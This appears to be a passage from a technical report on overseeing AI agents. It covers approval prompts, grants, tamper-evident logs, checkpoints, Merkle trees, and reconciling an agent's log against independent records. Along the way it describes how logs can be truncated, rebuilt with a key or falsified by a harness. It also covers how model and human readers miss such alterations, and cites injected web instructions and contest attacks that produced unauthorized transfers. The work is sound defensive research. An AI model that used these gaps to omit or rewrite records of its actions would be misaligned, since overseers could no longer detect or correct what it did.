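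A call that exactly matches its grant can still cause changes that nobody approved. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, an approved update sets off a database *trigger*, a rule that makes further changes automatically, and the trigger inserts an unapproved notification. EffectMatch compares the changes with the approved outcome before they become final, and cancels both when it finds the extra one. In the authors' tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and deliberate fault. If a payment has already gone to another company, EffectMatch can't cancel it and can only flag the problem and stop later steps.

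### Approving every action or a defined batch

Asking a person to approve every action produces the most specific records, but people often approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%). They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

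Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, and approved 46.1% of the out-of-task requests. A third group wrote standing rules for four broad categories, such as spending money. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts and approved 66.8% of the out-of-task requests that reached them (133 of 199). The groups' approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people in the third group saw only the requests their own rules sent them. No real money was at stake, which may have made everyone more willing to approve.

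The content of the prompt seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to email it to the auditor. A grant that lists the auditor and the file's hash would still match this email, because the hash shows only that the file is the one the person approved.

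| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The evidence that the summary prevents more unsafe approvals than the full log is weak. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, and the analysis was not preregistered. The better-informed decisions also took about twice as long as those based on a short description, and few managers would spend half a minute on each of several hundred refunds.

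A decision record should distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one, because many people avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. These figures don't give a failure rate, because incident reports are not a random sample of agent use.

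Operators should be careful about treating past approvals as permission for future actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Two hundred clicks on "allow" are therefore weak evidence that the person wanted to give standing permission. Zhu and Wang add that an attacker could flood reviewers with plausible requests until the reviewers stop reading them.

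Zhao and colleagues prefer to have a person approve a defined batch through the authorization server. A manager might review a list of twelve refunds, each with an order, card and amount, and issue a grant that allows each refund once. An investigator can check a refund against its line in the list as easily as against a separate grant. The manager can spend longer on one list than on twelve separate requests, but a careless approval then authorizes twelve refunds instead of one. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested such a batch, so the argument for it is that it saves time and is easy to audit.

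Batch approval works only when the arguments that determine each action's effect are known in advance. Zhu and Wang consider a user who asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user picks. Their system issues one certificate for the search and, after the user has chosen a record, another for the deletion. Approving both at the start would let the agent choose what to delete. Large or unusual payments should also require separate approval, through a prompt that states the consequence.

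With either method, the approval record shows at best that someone using the manager's account approved $180 to a particular card at a particular time, not what that person understood. An operator can also keep a copy of the prompt and record how long the manager took to answer. A prompt that omitted the amount, or an answer after half a second, would suggest that the manager did not make an informed decision, but a complete prompt and a slow answer would not prove that the decision was informed. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants who saw the summary scored 81.7% on comprehension, yet they approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests.

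## Detecting changes to a log

A record of a manager's approval helps an investigator only if nobody has changed it since the authorization server wrote it. An intruder who tricked an agent into making a payment may want to delete the evidence, and an operator in a dispute with a customer may want to add an approval that nobody gave. Security engineers call a log *tamper-evident* if a later reader can detect such changes. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to make logs tamper-evident that takes little computation and works on a machine that an attacker might later capture. Agent logs from 2026 use many of the same techniques.

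### Append-only storage

The simplest protection is storage that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. In an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

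An agent should at least be unable to edit its own log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a design in which the harness writes each record to a store that the agent can't modify. An agent that has followed hidden instructions on a web page therefore can't erase the evidence. The design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the store, a threat the paper treats as out of scope. Whoever administers the storage may be able to copy the log, edit the copy and present it as the original.

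### A chain of four entries

In a *hash chain*, the hash stored with each entry depends on every entry before it. For entry i, the logging software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record(i))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log contains four decisions.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
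| 1 | 14:02, allow, refund $40 | h(1) = H(h(0) ‖ record(1)) |
| 2 | 14:07, deny, charge $500 | h(2) = H(h(1) ‖ record(2)) |
| 3 | 14:09, allow, refund $180 | h(3) = H(h(2) ‖ record(3)) |
| 4 | 14:15, escalate, refund $950 | h(4) = H(h(3) ‖ record(4)) |

To check the log, a verifier starts from h(0), recomputes every hash and compares the results with the stored values.

If someone changes "deny" to "allow" in entry 2, the recomputed hash no longer matches the stored h(2). Replacing h(2) as well only moves the mismatch to entry 3, because the software computed h(3) from the old h(2).

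If someone deletes entry 3, the verifier goes from entry 2 to entry 4 and computes H(h(2) ‖ record(4)). The stored h(4) was computed from h(3), so the two values differ.

A verifier can also report where the chain breaks. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorization service that runs outside the agent's machine, distinguishes between a gap in the sequence numbers, a wrong previous hash, and an entry that doesn't match its own hash. These reports don't recover the original text or show whether a person or a faulty disk changed it. Reformatting an entry can also break the chain, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores events in a fixed binary encoding.

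Computing the chain requires no secret, so someone who alters entry 2 can also recompute and replace h(2), h(3) and h(4), and the verifier will find nothing wrong. A hash chain alone therefore detects accidental changes and careless edits, but not changes by a careful attacker with write access.

### Signatures

If the policy check signs each h(i), an attacker without the private key can still recompute the hashes but can't sign them, so signature verification fails at entry 2 of the altered log. The chain is still needed because if four unlinked records were signed separately, someone could delete the third and the other three signatures would remain valid.

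Instead of a signature, some systems use a *message authentication code* (MAC), a value computed from the data and a secret key. The verifier needs the same key, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. A MAC therefore suits an operator checking its own records better than two companies in a dispute.

Signatures don't help if someone cuts off the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 4, which records the $950 request that went to a manager, the remaining hashes and signatures are still correct, and the log looks as if the agent stopped at 14:09.

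They also don't help against someone who has the signing key. That person can change entry 2, recompute the chain, and sign all four entries again. The result is identical to a log that contained the false entry from the start. Designs often exclude this case by assumption. Uchibeke assumes nobody has compromised OAP's signing keys. The guarantee in *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing harm in groups of agents, doesn't cover an insider who signs with a valid key. AUDITA attributes such an entry to the key's holder.

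### Keys that change

Someone who steals a log's current key should not be able to forge earlier entries. Bellare and Yee named this property *forward integrity* in 1997, and *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable chat transcripts, also explains it.

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme changes the MAC key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret, A(1). The logging machine uses A(1) to compute a MAC for entry 1, hashes A(1) to get A(2), and erases A(1). It repeats these steps with the new key for each later entry. Anyone who has A(1) can calculate all the later keys, but it isn't feasible to reverse the hash function and recover an earlier key from a later one.

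An attacker who breaks in after the machine has written entry 4 and erased A(4) finds only A(5). The attacker can't change entry 2 without A(2), which no longer exists on that machine. They can delete entry 4 but can't write a false replacement, because that would require A(4). An attacker who arrives in the small gap after the machine writes entry 4 but before it erases A(4) can forge that entry as well.

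The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can calculate every key and check the log. Checking one entry requires deriving all the keys before it, which *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists as a limitation. For a log of a few thousand decisions, this takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. A greater concern is that the trusted machine can also forge entries. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, combined changing keys with public verification, which lets outsiders check a log without being able to write to it.

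Changing a log's keys over time makes it harder to hide that the log was shortened, but only if the log has a closing entry. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes this entry and then erases the last key, so an attacker who later shortens the log can't write a new closing entry. But an agent's log may stay open for months, and an open log looks normal even if its latest entries have been deleted.

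The scheme also relies on the logging machine to erase its old keys. An intruder can't recover an erased key, but an operator who planned to rewrite the log could have kept a copy of A(1). No key scheme protects entries written after a takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

### A checkpoint held by another party

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the latest chain hash and the number of entries, which the operator sends to another party. Suppose an auditor receives "4 entries, h(4)" at 15:00. If the operator later produces a log with only three entries, the count shows that one is missing. If someone uses the signing key to rebuild the chain with false entries, the final hash won't match h(4). Both altered logs are valid on their own, so the changes can be detected only by comparing the logs with a copy that the attacker can't alter.

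The table shows the result for each change. Each column adds a protection to those on its left.

| Change | Hash chain | Signatures or MACs | Changing keys | Outside checkpoint after entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter entry 2, leave the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 3, leave the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Alter entry 2 and recompute the hashes, without a key | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
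| Cut off entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Rebuild the chain with a key stolen after entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Rebuild the chain with the first key | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The checkpoint protects only the entries recorded before it. If the auditor receives one every hour and the operator realises at 14:20 that the $180 refund in entry 3 was a mistake, the operator has until 15:00 to rewrite the entry, and the 15:00 checkpoint will match the false version. With a checkpoint every minute, the operator would have had to rewrite it by 14:10, ten minutes before noticing the mistake. The time between checkpoints therefore limits how long anyone has to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

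The formal guarantees have the same limit. The proof in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) does not cover the removal of entries added since the last checkpoint, which in that system come from at most one iteration of the agent's loop. *AUDITA*'s theorem covers only batches of messages that the system has already sealed and published.

An operator can gain time to rewrite entries by sending a checkpoint late. The auditor should therefore expect checkpoints on a fixed schedule, even when the agent has done nothing, and treat a missing one as a warning. A schedule based on the number of entries is riskier for an agent that makes few decisions. At 50 decisions a day, a checkpoint every 1,000 entries would give the operator 20 days to rewrite entries.

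Checkpoints also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, and a separate log fixes the receipt's arrival time. If a thief takes the service's key at 15:00 and the service revokes it at 16:00, only receipts logged in that hour are in doubt. Someone has to work out when the theft happened, which may be hard.

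The auditor needs only a few dozen bytes and learns nothing about the payments. But a checkpoint can't restore a lost record, so someone must also keep a copy of the log. Schneier and Kelsey note that if a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, the logging machine can send every entry there as it writes it. This is practical for an agent that makes a few thousand decisions, if the operator is willing to let the other party hold the records, encrypted or not.

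Two organisations can also hold checkpoints for each other. In another of Schneier and Kelsey's protocols, machines exchange their current chain hashes and each enters the other's hash in its own log. An attacker would then have to alter both logs to rewrite either one unnoticed.

A dishonest operator might keep two logs from the start, sending checkpoints from one to its auditor and checkpoints from the other to a customer. Each log would match the checkpoints its reader holds. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore requires either that auditors compare the checkpoints they receive or that the operator publish them where everyone gets the same ones.

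### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint means going through every entry between them. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four-entry log, the software hashes each record to get a(1) to a(4), then computes

- n(1,2) = H(a(1) ‖ a(2))
- n(3,4) = H(a(3) ‖ a(4))
- root = H(n(1,2) ‖ n(3,4))

The operator sends the root to the auditor as the checkpoint. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the operator supplies record(3), a(4) and n(1,2). The auditor hashes the record to get a(3), combines it with a(4) to get n(3,4), combines that with n(1,2), and compares the result with the root. This is a *proof of inclusion*, which here requires the operator to supply two hashes along with the record.

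Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 4,096 (2¹²) entries has 12 levels above the records, so the proof contains 12 hashes, or 384 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

A *proof of consistency* shows that a later log still contains all the entries of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor has a root from when the log had 3,000 entries and another from when it had 4,096. The first 3,000 entries divide into seven complete subtrees, of 2,048, 512, 256, 128, 32, 16 and 8 entries. The next 1,096 divide into three, of 8, 64 and 1,024. The auditor can recompute the old root from the first seven subtree hashes and the new root from all ten. If both match, the operator hasn't changed any of the first 3,000 entries.

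For either kind of proof, Crosby and Wallach give a general upper limit of twice the tree's depth, or 24 hashes for 4,096 entries. Their limit is higher because it also covers partly full trees and proofs that include the path to a particular entry.

In Crosby and Wallach's test on 80 million entries from ordinary system logs, a proof from the tree for a random entry took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. An agent's decision log is usually much smaller. At 512 bytes per record, all 4,096 entries take 2 megabytes, and an auditor could recompute the whole chain almost instantly. The tree is still useful at this size because it lets an operator prove that one refund is in the log without showing the auditor records about other customers.

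Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to prove that a list of search results is complete. The software flags every refusal, and each node in the tree has a flag if either node below it does. In the four-entry log, n(1,2) would have a flag because entry 2 is a refusal, while n(3,4) would not. An auditor who asks for all refusals receives entry 2 and the hash n(3,4), whose missing flag shows that neither entry 3 nor entry 4 is recorded as a refusal. The operator must choose the flags when setting up the log, and a refusal that the software never recorded will still be missing from the results.

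These methods reveal changes only if someone checks the log. An operator who knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint can alter the entries before it undetected, whatever structure the log uses.

### Tests on agent logs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a recorder for agent actions, adding one protection at a time. They generated artificial logs of 10,000 events, including file edits, database queries and approvals, and tampered with them at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how often the verifier detected the change.

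| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain failed to detect a change at one position in ten, the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle tree detected that change because the recorder had already computed a tree over each batch of 100 events. The verifier raised no false alarms.

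These percentages are little guide to how well the log would withstand a skilled attacker. The chain uses no secret key, so someone with write access could have recomputed it after each edit. The verifier could detect edits near the start only because the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who also rebuilt the locally stored trees would have defeated the third configuration. The attack in the last row is closest to a full rebuild, and only the outside checkpoints detected it. The paper warns that, after a break-in, detecting whether the end of the log has been cut off requires copies on another machine.

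*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain protected by message authentication codes (MACs). The test ran five attacks 100 times each on ten-entry logs: changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping two entries, inserting a random MAC, and replacing a MAC while updating the link to it. The verifier detected all 500 attempts. Repeating the attacks adds little evidence, because a MAC check rejects any such change unless the attacker has the key or guesses a valid MAC. The test didn't include an attacker who had the key or one who cut off the end of the log, the cases where a chain of MACs is weakest.

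The protections add very little time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The paper describes the recorder's totals as overhead, but the actual increase was about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred closed a batch and took far longer, about 30 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, though a production system could do that work in the background. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, and found an increase of about 14 microseconds. They used these runs to measure speed, not to test tampering.

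Shah and Kathrotia measured similar overhead over 20,000 calls to their harness. Recording a tool call, including the harness's checks, took a median of 22.1 microseconds and 711 bytes. Their 240 test runs contained deliberate faults in the agent's behaviour, such as a reused approval, so the high detection rates they report don't measure resistance to log tampering. OAP takes about 53 milliseconds to return a decision, roughly a thousand times longer than any of these recorders takes to add an entry.

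### Checkpoints on a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a *blockchain*, a public record that many computers maintain jointly and no single party can easily rewrite. Each checkpoint contains the hash for a batch of events and a link to the previous batch. They measured the computing charge for 100 checkpoints on a test network and then estimated the price. The estimates below cover 100,000 events at one per second, on Ethereum or on a cheaper network built on top of it.

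| Events per checkpoint | Time available for rewriting | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Checkpointing a log of 4,096 decisions every 100 events would cost about $280 on Ethereum or 9 cents on the cheaper network, though fees change. The cheaper networks often rely on a single operator to process transactions, so an outage at that operator could delay checkpoints.

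A hash held by an honest auditor is as useful for detecting a rewritten log as the same hash on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that a blockchain has the advantage that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on an auditor or timestamping service that both trust. Anyone with the records and the proof can check them against the public hash, even if the operator has gone out of business. Publishing the hash also makes it harder to show different checkpoints to different people, although Crosby and Wallach suggest that a newspaper could serve the same purpose.

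A reader must still know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the operator's recorder, since a dishonest operator could otherwise publish two logs from two accounts and later choose between them. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator announce its account separately, for instance in a signed document. The other party should get that announcement before any dispute begins. It also needs access to the records, because the blockchain contains only hashes.

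The paper compares the blockchain with auditors and timestamping services by argument, without testing them against each other. In its tests, only the blockchain version allowed neutral verification, but none of the other versions had an outside checkpoint. The paper acknowledges that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. An online shop and its payment processor could agree on one in their contract, and would then have little reason to use a blockchain.

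## Finding missing entries and judging a claim about the agent

Suppose the online shop's decision log contains 41 allow decisions for refunds on Tuesday, and the payment processor's statement lists 42 refunds. The log's hash chain is intact, its signatures are valid, and its last hash matches the auditor's checkpoint. These protections cover only entries that the software wrote, so they don't help explain the extra refund, and the log may be incomplete despite its integrity.

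### How entries go missing

Some actions never reach the policy check. The harness may fail to call the hook, and Uchibeke limits OAP's scope to actions that involve a tool call. A permitted call can also do more than its entry suggests. If an agent runs a script that issues a refund through the processor's website, the decision log shows that the script was allowed to run but doesn't mention the refund. Uchibeke cites guidance from NVIDIA that an application can't track what happens after it hands control to another program.

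A crash can destroy an entry before the software saves it. Each of OAP's entries is at risk for about 9 milliseconds, because OAP writes to the log after returning its decision. Over 5,000 decisions in a month, that adds up to 45 seconds, so a crash at a random moment would have about a 1 in 58,000 chance of destroying an entry. The actual chance could be higher because crashes aren't random. A request may overload the service and crash it before the request's own entry is saved, and slow storage can make the wait much longer than 9 milliseconds.

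Saving each entry before returning the decision would raise the agent's wait from about 53 milliseconds to about 62. This would add about a third of a second to a session with 40 tool calls, which is little compared with the time the tools take to run. Uchibeke estimates that a typical call takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds. The bigger drawback is that the agent has to stop whenever the log's storage is down. That is usually worth accepting for payments, though perhaps not for reading a calendar.

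Even when the entry is saved first, a crash could leave an allow entry for a refund that never took place. An investigator can at least look for that refund in the processor's records, whereas a missing entry leaves no sign in the log that there is anything to look for.

Operators often save storage by *sampling* traces, which means keeping only a fraction of them. A 10% sample may be enough to measure how fast an agent runs, but there is a 90% chance that it omits the trace of any particular refund. On a platform that records policy decisions inside the trace, as Amazon's does, a sampling setting meant for performance data could also discard the records of those decisions.

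Entries can also disappear during export. Software often collects log entries in memory and sends them to a central store in batches, and a batch may be lost if the connection fails or the store rejects it. Sequence numbers reveal the loss only if the software assigned them before sending. If the central store numbers entries as they arrive and receives 41, it numbers them 1 to 41 with no gap, however many were lost.

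Finally, someone who controls the harness can make it skip an entry. Sequence numbers don't reveal the omission, because the harness gives the next number to the next entry it writes.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the record afterwards. They first had a language model examine the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and quote the file and line behind each verdict. No framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only audit log, one with a checksum that the same software computed, and the other thirteen had none. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The sample that human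 reviewers checked didn't include this property, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then ran five of these harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice using Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran three of the harnesses another 84 times with GPT-5.5.

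To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers used a script to make altered copies of 115 records from the first set of runs. In each copy, the script removed one message or tool result, rewrote one (for example, reporting a failed test as passed), or added one that never existed. The researchers revised the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, could no longer pick out the copy significantly more often than chance. It was right 57.5% of the time. A DeepSeek model was right 60.9% of the time, which was above chance, so some changes still left traces.

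Three models read the records one at a time. Twenty people also read them, with three people judging each copy.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Omissions flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five of the clean records, which would make its warnings hard to use. DeepSeek flagged records with a missing item about as often as it flagged clean ones.

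The models were much better at identifying what had gone wrong with the software, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs with the record and at most 17% with only the final code. But they labelled 87% to 96% of their citations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found that 41% to 69% did. An investigator who asks a model to read a log may therefore get the right explanation along with an unjustified assurance that the log supports it.

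The SWE-agent harness lost information without any tampering. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of its 28 records from the GPT-5.5 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

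The same fault could hide an attempted refund. Suppose a model's reply contains calls for two harmless searches and a forbidden refund, and the harness rejects the reply before the policy check. No refund takes place, but the decision log has no record of the attempt.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Financial auditors distinguish *occurrence*, meaning that recorded events really happened, from completeness. Zhao and colleagues apply the same distinction to agents and test both properties by *reconciliation*, matching the agent's log with an independent record entry by entry. The investigator tests occurrence by checking whether each entry in the agent's log has a counterpart in the independent record, and completeness by checking whether each event in the independent record appears in the agent's log.

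Checking in both directions is necessary because totals can hide mismatches. If only 40 of the shop's 41 allow decisions matched a refund, one allow would have no refund and two refunds would have no allow, although the totals differ by only one. With one more unmatched allow, the totals would be equal, but the two unexplained refunds would remain.

A mismatch justifies investigation but doesn't prove a violation, because the processor may have completed a Tuesday refund after midnight, or an employee may have issued a refund by hand. The investigator can check the following day's records for late refunds, but matching repeated refunds for the same amount requires a correlation identifier or something similar.

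Uchibeke's own figures contain a mismatch of this kind. In a public contest, people tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, but OAP had allowed only 581. Uchibeke explains that the other seven succeeded before the company had fully connected OAP to the agent, but also says that 202 attempts never reached OAP because the model declined to request a transfer. Those 202 must include the seven successes without an OAP decision, so the model can't have declined every time, and Uchibeke in effect treated a missing entry as evidence that no transfer happened.

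Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation with a ledger kept outside the harness by the *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which the agent ran. The ledger recorded messages between the harness and the model, and the programs the harness started. The harness had omitted any item that appeared only in the ledger, and had added any item that appeared only in its own record.

On the GPT-5.5 runs, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed every rule before those records existed. They also found that the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger byte for byte. The comparison detected 109 of 115 altered copies from the DeepSeek runs. It did far better than any reader, but these results come from coding tasks in a sandbox that the researchers controlled.

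The comparison also needs rules written for each log format. On the first set of runs, the check for added items, used without the original record, flagged as many as 26 of 28 clean records in one format. The 84 GPT-5.5 records, which produced no false alarms, include the 19 from SWE-agent that lacked tool calls, so the rules evidently did not count that known fault as an alteration. An operator comparing logs for the first time will probably need time to learn which mismatches are normal.

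A second record can reveal alterations only to material that it captures. In the first set of runs, the ledger held the model's messages and tool arguments but not the tools' results. The check for omissions detected 81% of the 72 alterations to material in the ledger and none of the 43 alterations to other material.

In a further test, the researchers made a harness write false records from the start. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own log. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included an added claim about a test that never happened. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the ledger exposed every false record.

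Zhao and colleagues cite this result as 0 of 28 detected by the hash chain and 28 of 28 by the outside log. They cite the paper under an earlier subtitle, "Can an auditor trust the record a deployed agent harness writes?", but the current version, whose subtitle begins "Who can audit", contains the same result. The zero was predictable, since the harness computed the chain over entries that were already false. The 28 detections are more informative, though they come from a single harness that falsified its records in only two ways.

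Readers couldn't spot the missing replies in this test. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 shortened records as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of 14 shortened records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

### Claims that records can settle

A company is more likely to make a claim to its customers, such as "a person approves every external email," than to publish its logs. Zhao and colleagues call such a claim *auditable* if it specifies, before anyone examines the evidence, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" isn't auditable because it doesn't identify a policy, a period or a record.

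The paper analyses six common claims. Four of them concern logging and authorization directly.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Every external action is logged | Reconciliation in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a person approved, covering each action and its arguments and valid at the time | What the person understood |
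| The agent follows policy P | The policy's text and version, applied to the records in the two rows above | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a chain that match an outside checkpoint, plus a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and any event missing from both records |

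Nian and colleagues describe three possible results for a single action: it complies, it violates the policy, or the record is insufficient to decide. Zhao and colleagues extend this to claims about many actions. A claim that every action in a given scope met a policy is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one violated it. The claim is *supported* if the records show that every action in scope was recorded and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must say which record is missing.

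A short proof shows why a log written by the agent and its operators can't support such a claim on its own. Suppose the policy requires a grant for every email, and the agent's log contains two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. This log fits two possible histories:

- The agent sent only a and b, so the claim is true.
- The agent also sent c without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

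An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both histories, so must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Zhao and colleagues call a rule *sound* if it never returns either wrong verdict, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" here.

The argument works for a log of any length, because one more violating email could always be missing. Signatures don't change this, since the operator can sign a and b in either history. An outside checkpoint doesn't change it either, because it covers only the entries the operator submitted. The log of a mail server run by someone else does help, because it contains c only in the second history.

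The proof is consistent with the readers' partial success in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Deleting a message from a finished record can leave traces, such as a reply to a question that is no longer there, and a reader can guess from them that something is missing. A sound rule can't rely on guesses, and a harness that omits a message as it writes the log may leave no traces.

### The external-email case

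Zhao and colleagues illustrate the three verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim auditable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of policy P-7 requires each of these emails to be covered by a grant from the authorization server. The grant must state the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email.

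The narrower claim excludes emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential paragraph into one without affecting the verdict. Customers who read the original statement might reasonably have expected it to cover such emails.

The auditor has the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The paper considers five states of the evidence.

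| State | Agent's records | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | List of tools and an approval setting | Not examined | Not examined | March claim undecidable |
| B: email `tx-19` | Refers to grant `g-5531` | A person approved that grant for this recipient and file | Delivery to the same recipient, same file hash | Email complies |
| C: email `tx-23` | Confirmation in the chat interface, no grant | Complete log, no matching grant | Delivery matches the agent's entry | Email violates P-7, so March claim contradicted |
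| D: email `tx-31` | No grant or correlation identifier | Log for that hour lost | No evidence of a grant | Email undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | No entry, though the log's chain and signatures are valid | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Email undecidable |

In State A, the settings show that the agent could email any outside address and that the firm had configured an approval step. They don't show which emails the agent sent in March or whether anyone approved them.

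The email in State B counts as compliant because three separately written records agree. The authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Since the gateway didn't check the grant before delivery, the auditor can be sure of the order only if the two clocks differed by less than four seconds. Even if the order were certain, one compliant email wouldn't support a claim about the whole month.

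State C contains the violation. Someone using the account `user:alvarez` clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, but P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, and the server's log contains none for this email. The user may well have wanted to send it. The verdict covers only whether the email met the policy, not the user's intent or anyone's legal responsibility.

This verdict also requires that the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant. P-7 lets a person approve a batch of documents in advance, so that period may be much longer than the minute before the email. If the server had lost an hour of entries from the previous day, a valid grant might have been among them, and `tx-23` would become undecidable too.

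`tx-31` in State D presents this difficulty because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. It would therefore be an error to report a violation, but the auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

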